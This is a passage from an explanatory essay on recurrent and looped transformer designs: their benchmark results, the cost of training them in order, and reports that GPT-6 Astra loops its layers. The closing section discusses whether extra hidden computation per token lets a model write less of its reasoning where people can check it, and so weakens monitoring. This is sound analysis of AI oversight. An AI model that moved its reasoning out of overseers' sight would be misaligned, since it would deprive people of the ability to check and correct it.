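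However, the advantage of carry-over is mostly that it lets a smaller model perform about as well as a larger one. With equal training computation, an ordinary model with twice as many layers stayed ahead throughout, although its lead shrank from 0.014 to 0.001 bits per byte as training increased. It had almost twice as many parameters and was trained on twice as much text. On this measure, then, carry-over provided no benefit that more layers couldn't.

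Bits per byte may also be the wrong measure for the question Mozer and colleagues ask. Ordinary text rarely requires a reader to follow dozens of changes that each depend on the last, so a model could become much better at this without its score changing noticeably. Huang and colleagues tested only small models and did not test reasoning.

*State Stream Transformer (SST)* (Aviss, 2025) adds another kind of link to models that others had already trained. It connects each layer to the same layer at the next token. Before the feed-forward part of a layer runs, the network mixes in a little of what that layer produced for the previous token. The state can then stay at the same layer from one token to the next instead of having to move up, though it doesn't go back to the bottom of the network.

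Aviss first added this link to Llama 3.1 8B without any training. When half of the mixture came from the previous token, the model got stuck repeating itself. At about 2.7%, it wrote coherently and beat the unaltered model on two benchmarks, scoring 89% on school mathematics problems and 91% on science questions. But the altered model also ran two to four passes per token, so the gains may have come from the extra computation. Aviss also sees signs of metacognition in the model's answers, but text that sounds reflective is poor evidence that the model was monitoring its own state.

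In a second version, *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*, Aviss (2026) trained the link into a 27-billion-parameter model using mathematics problems. The model scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond, about 15 points more than the same model trained on the same data without the link. This is an upper bound, as Aviss says, because an oracle chose the best number of passes, from one to four, for each question. The result doesn't measure how well the model would do if it had to choose the number itself. An oracle can raise a score a lot. For example, random guessing on four-option questions gets 25% right, but four independent guesses include the right answer 68% of the time.

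Another approach is to make the cache changeable. *Bottlenecked Transformers*, by Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues, adds a small second network that runs whenever the model finishes a line of its reasoning. This network rewrites the keys and values from that line, along with a few older entries that attention picks out as relevant. Entries can therefore reflect later text, which is impossible in an ordinary cache. The idea comes from a neuroscience finding that recalling a memory makes it temporarily open to change. Across seven mathematics benchmarks and four models, the largest gain was 6.6 percentage points.

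None of this would help with the number-guessing games, because the text and the weights still determine both the vector that passes from one token to the next and any rewritten cache. Step recurrence does give a model a better way to update information that follows from the text.

### The cost of training in order

Any design that restores recurrence has to deal with the slow training that led Vaswani and colleagues to remove it. During training, the whole text is already known, so an ordinary transformer can process all its columns at once. If each column needs the previous column's finished result, a text of 2,048 tokens takes 2,048 steps in a row.

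Huang and colleagues avoid most of this with an approximation. They first run all the columns at once without proper carry-over and save the results. They then rerun every other column, giving each the saved vector from its left neighbour. Finally, they rerun the remaining columns, whose neighbours now have updated vectors. This takes about twice the computation of ordinary training. Aviss's second version also uses two passes, and each training step took 2.08 times as long.

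These approximations can be accurate. Aviss compared the two-pass method with the exact calculation on 92 tokens. The vectors inside the network differed noticeably, but the most likely next token was the same every time. The sample was small and came from four mathematics problems, and Aviss doesn't claim that the result holds for longer texts or other models.

Because of the approximations, the model also trains only on short chains. In the scheme with alternating columns, one column builds on a neighbour that built on a first-pass result, and the chain stops there. When the model is writing, the chain runs through the whole text. The longer chain evidently does no harm, because the scores above come from models run in that way. But the model is never trained to pass a value through a thousand updates, which is the ability Mozer and colleagues want.

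A related result suggests that such abilities don't automatically extend to more thought tokens than a model was trained with. One model in *Trading Depth for Time* was trained with up to two after each real token. It scored 0.776 bits per byte with two, but worsened to 0.782 with three and 0.787 with four.

Mozer and colleagues argue that the problem is unavoidable, because any model that can train entirely in parallel is limited in how it can update a state. They suggest doing most of the training in parallel and adding recurrence only at the end, or updating the state less often, for example once per sentence. The second idea fits the brain recordings of people listening to a story, which more closely matched the network that didn't update every level at every word.

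### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

Looping became a public issue in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Two days earlier, the technology news site The Information had reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, says the claim came from an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. The claim alarmed many AI safety researchers, including Greenblatt, because a model that can do more computation per token needs to write less of its reasoning where people can check it.

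Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that Astra loops. OpenAI has never published the number of layers in GPT-4, so nobody outside the company can calculate Astra's depth from his statement. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* takes his statement to mean that OpenAI probably limited Astra to fewer loops than it could have used.

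In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) considers whether looping hides Astra's reasoning and concludes that it isn't the reason for the model's shorter chains of thought. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it writes out less reasoning. Raschka points out that GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded that Sol was harder to interpret. OpenAI's documentation acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than before, but Raschka sees no evidence that looping is responsible.

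He is right that looping a few times is much like adding layers, which developers have always done. But a developer can increase the number of loops after training, as Huginn's users can, whereas adding layers means training new weights. Pachocki's statement describes the models OpenAI had at the time and doesn't limit later ones.

If Astra does loop its layers, the activity for each token lasts longer but still ends when the software picks the token. The results left in the cache can come from more steps, so later tokens have better results to draw on. Looping would not give Astra a state that it can keep updating. By Pachocki's figure, the longest series of one-by-one changes it could follow without writing is at most about twice what GPT-4 could manage. That would no longer hold if Astra kept only the last round's keys and values and had learned to use them to pass information back to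 its early layers. OpenAI hasn't said how Astra stores them, and when Hashim asked for more detail, the company referred him back to Pachocki's post.
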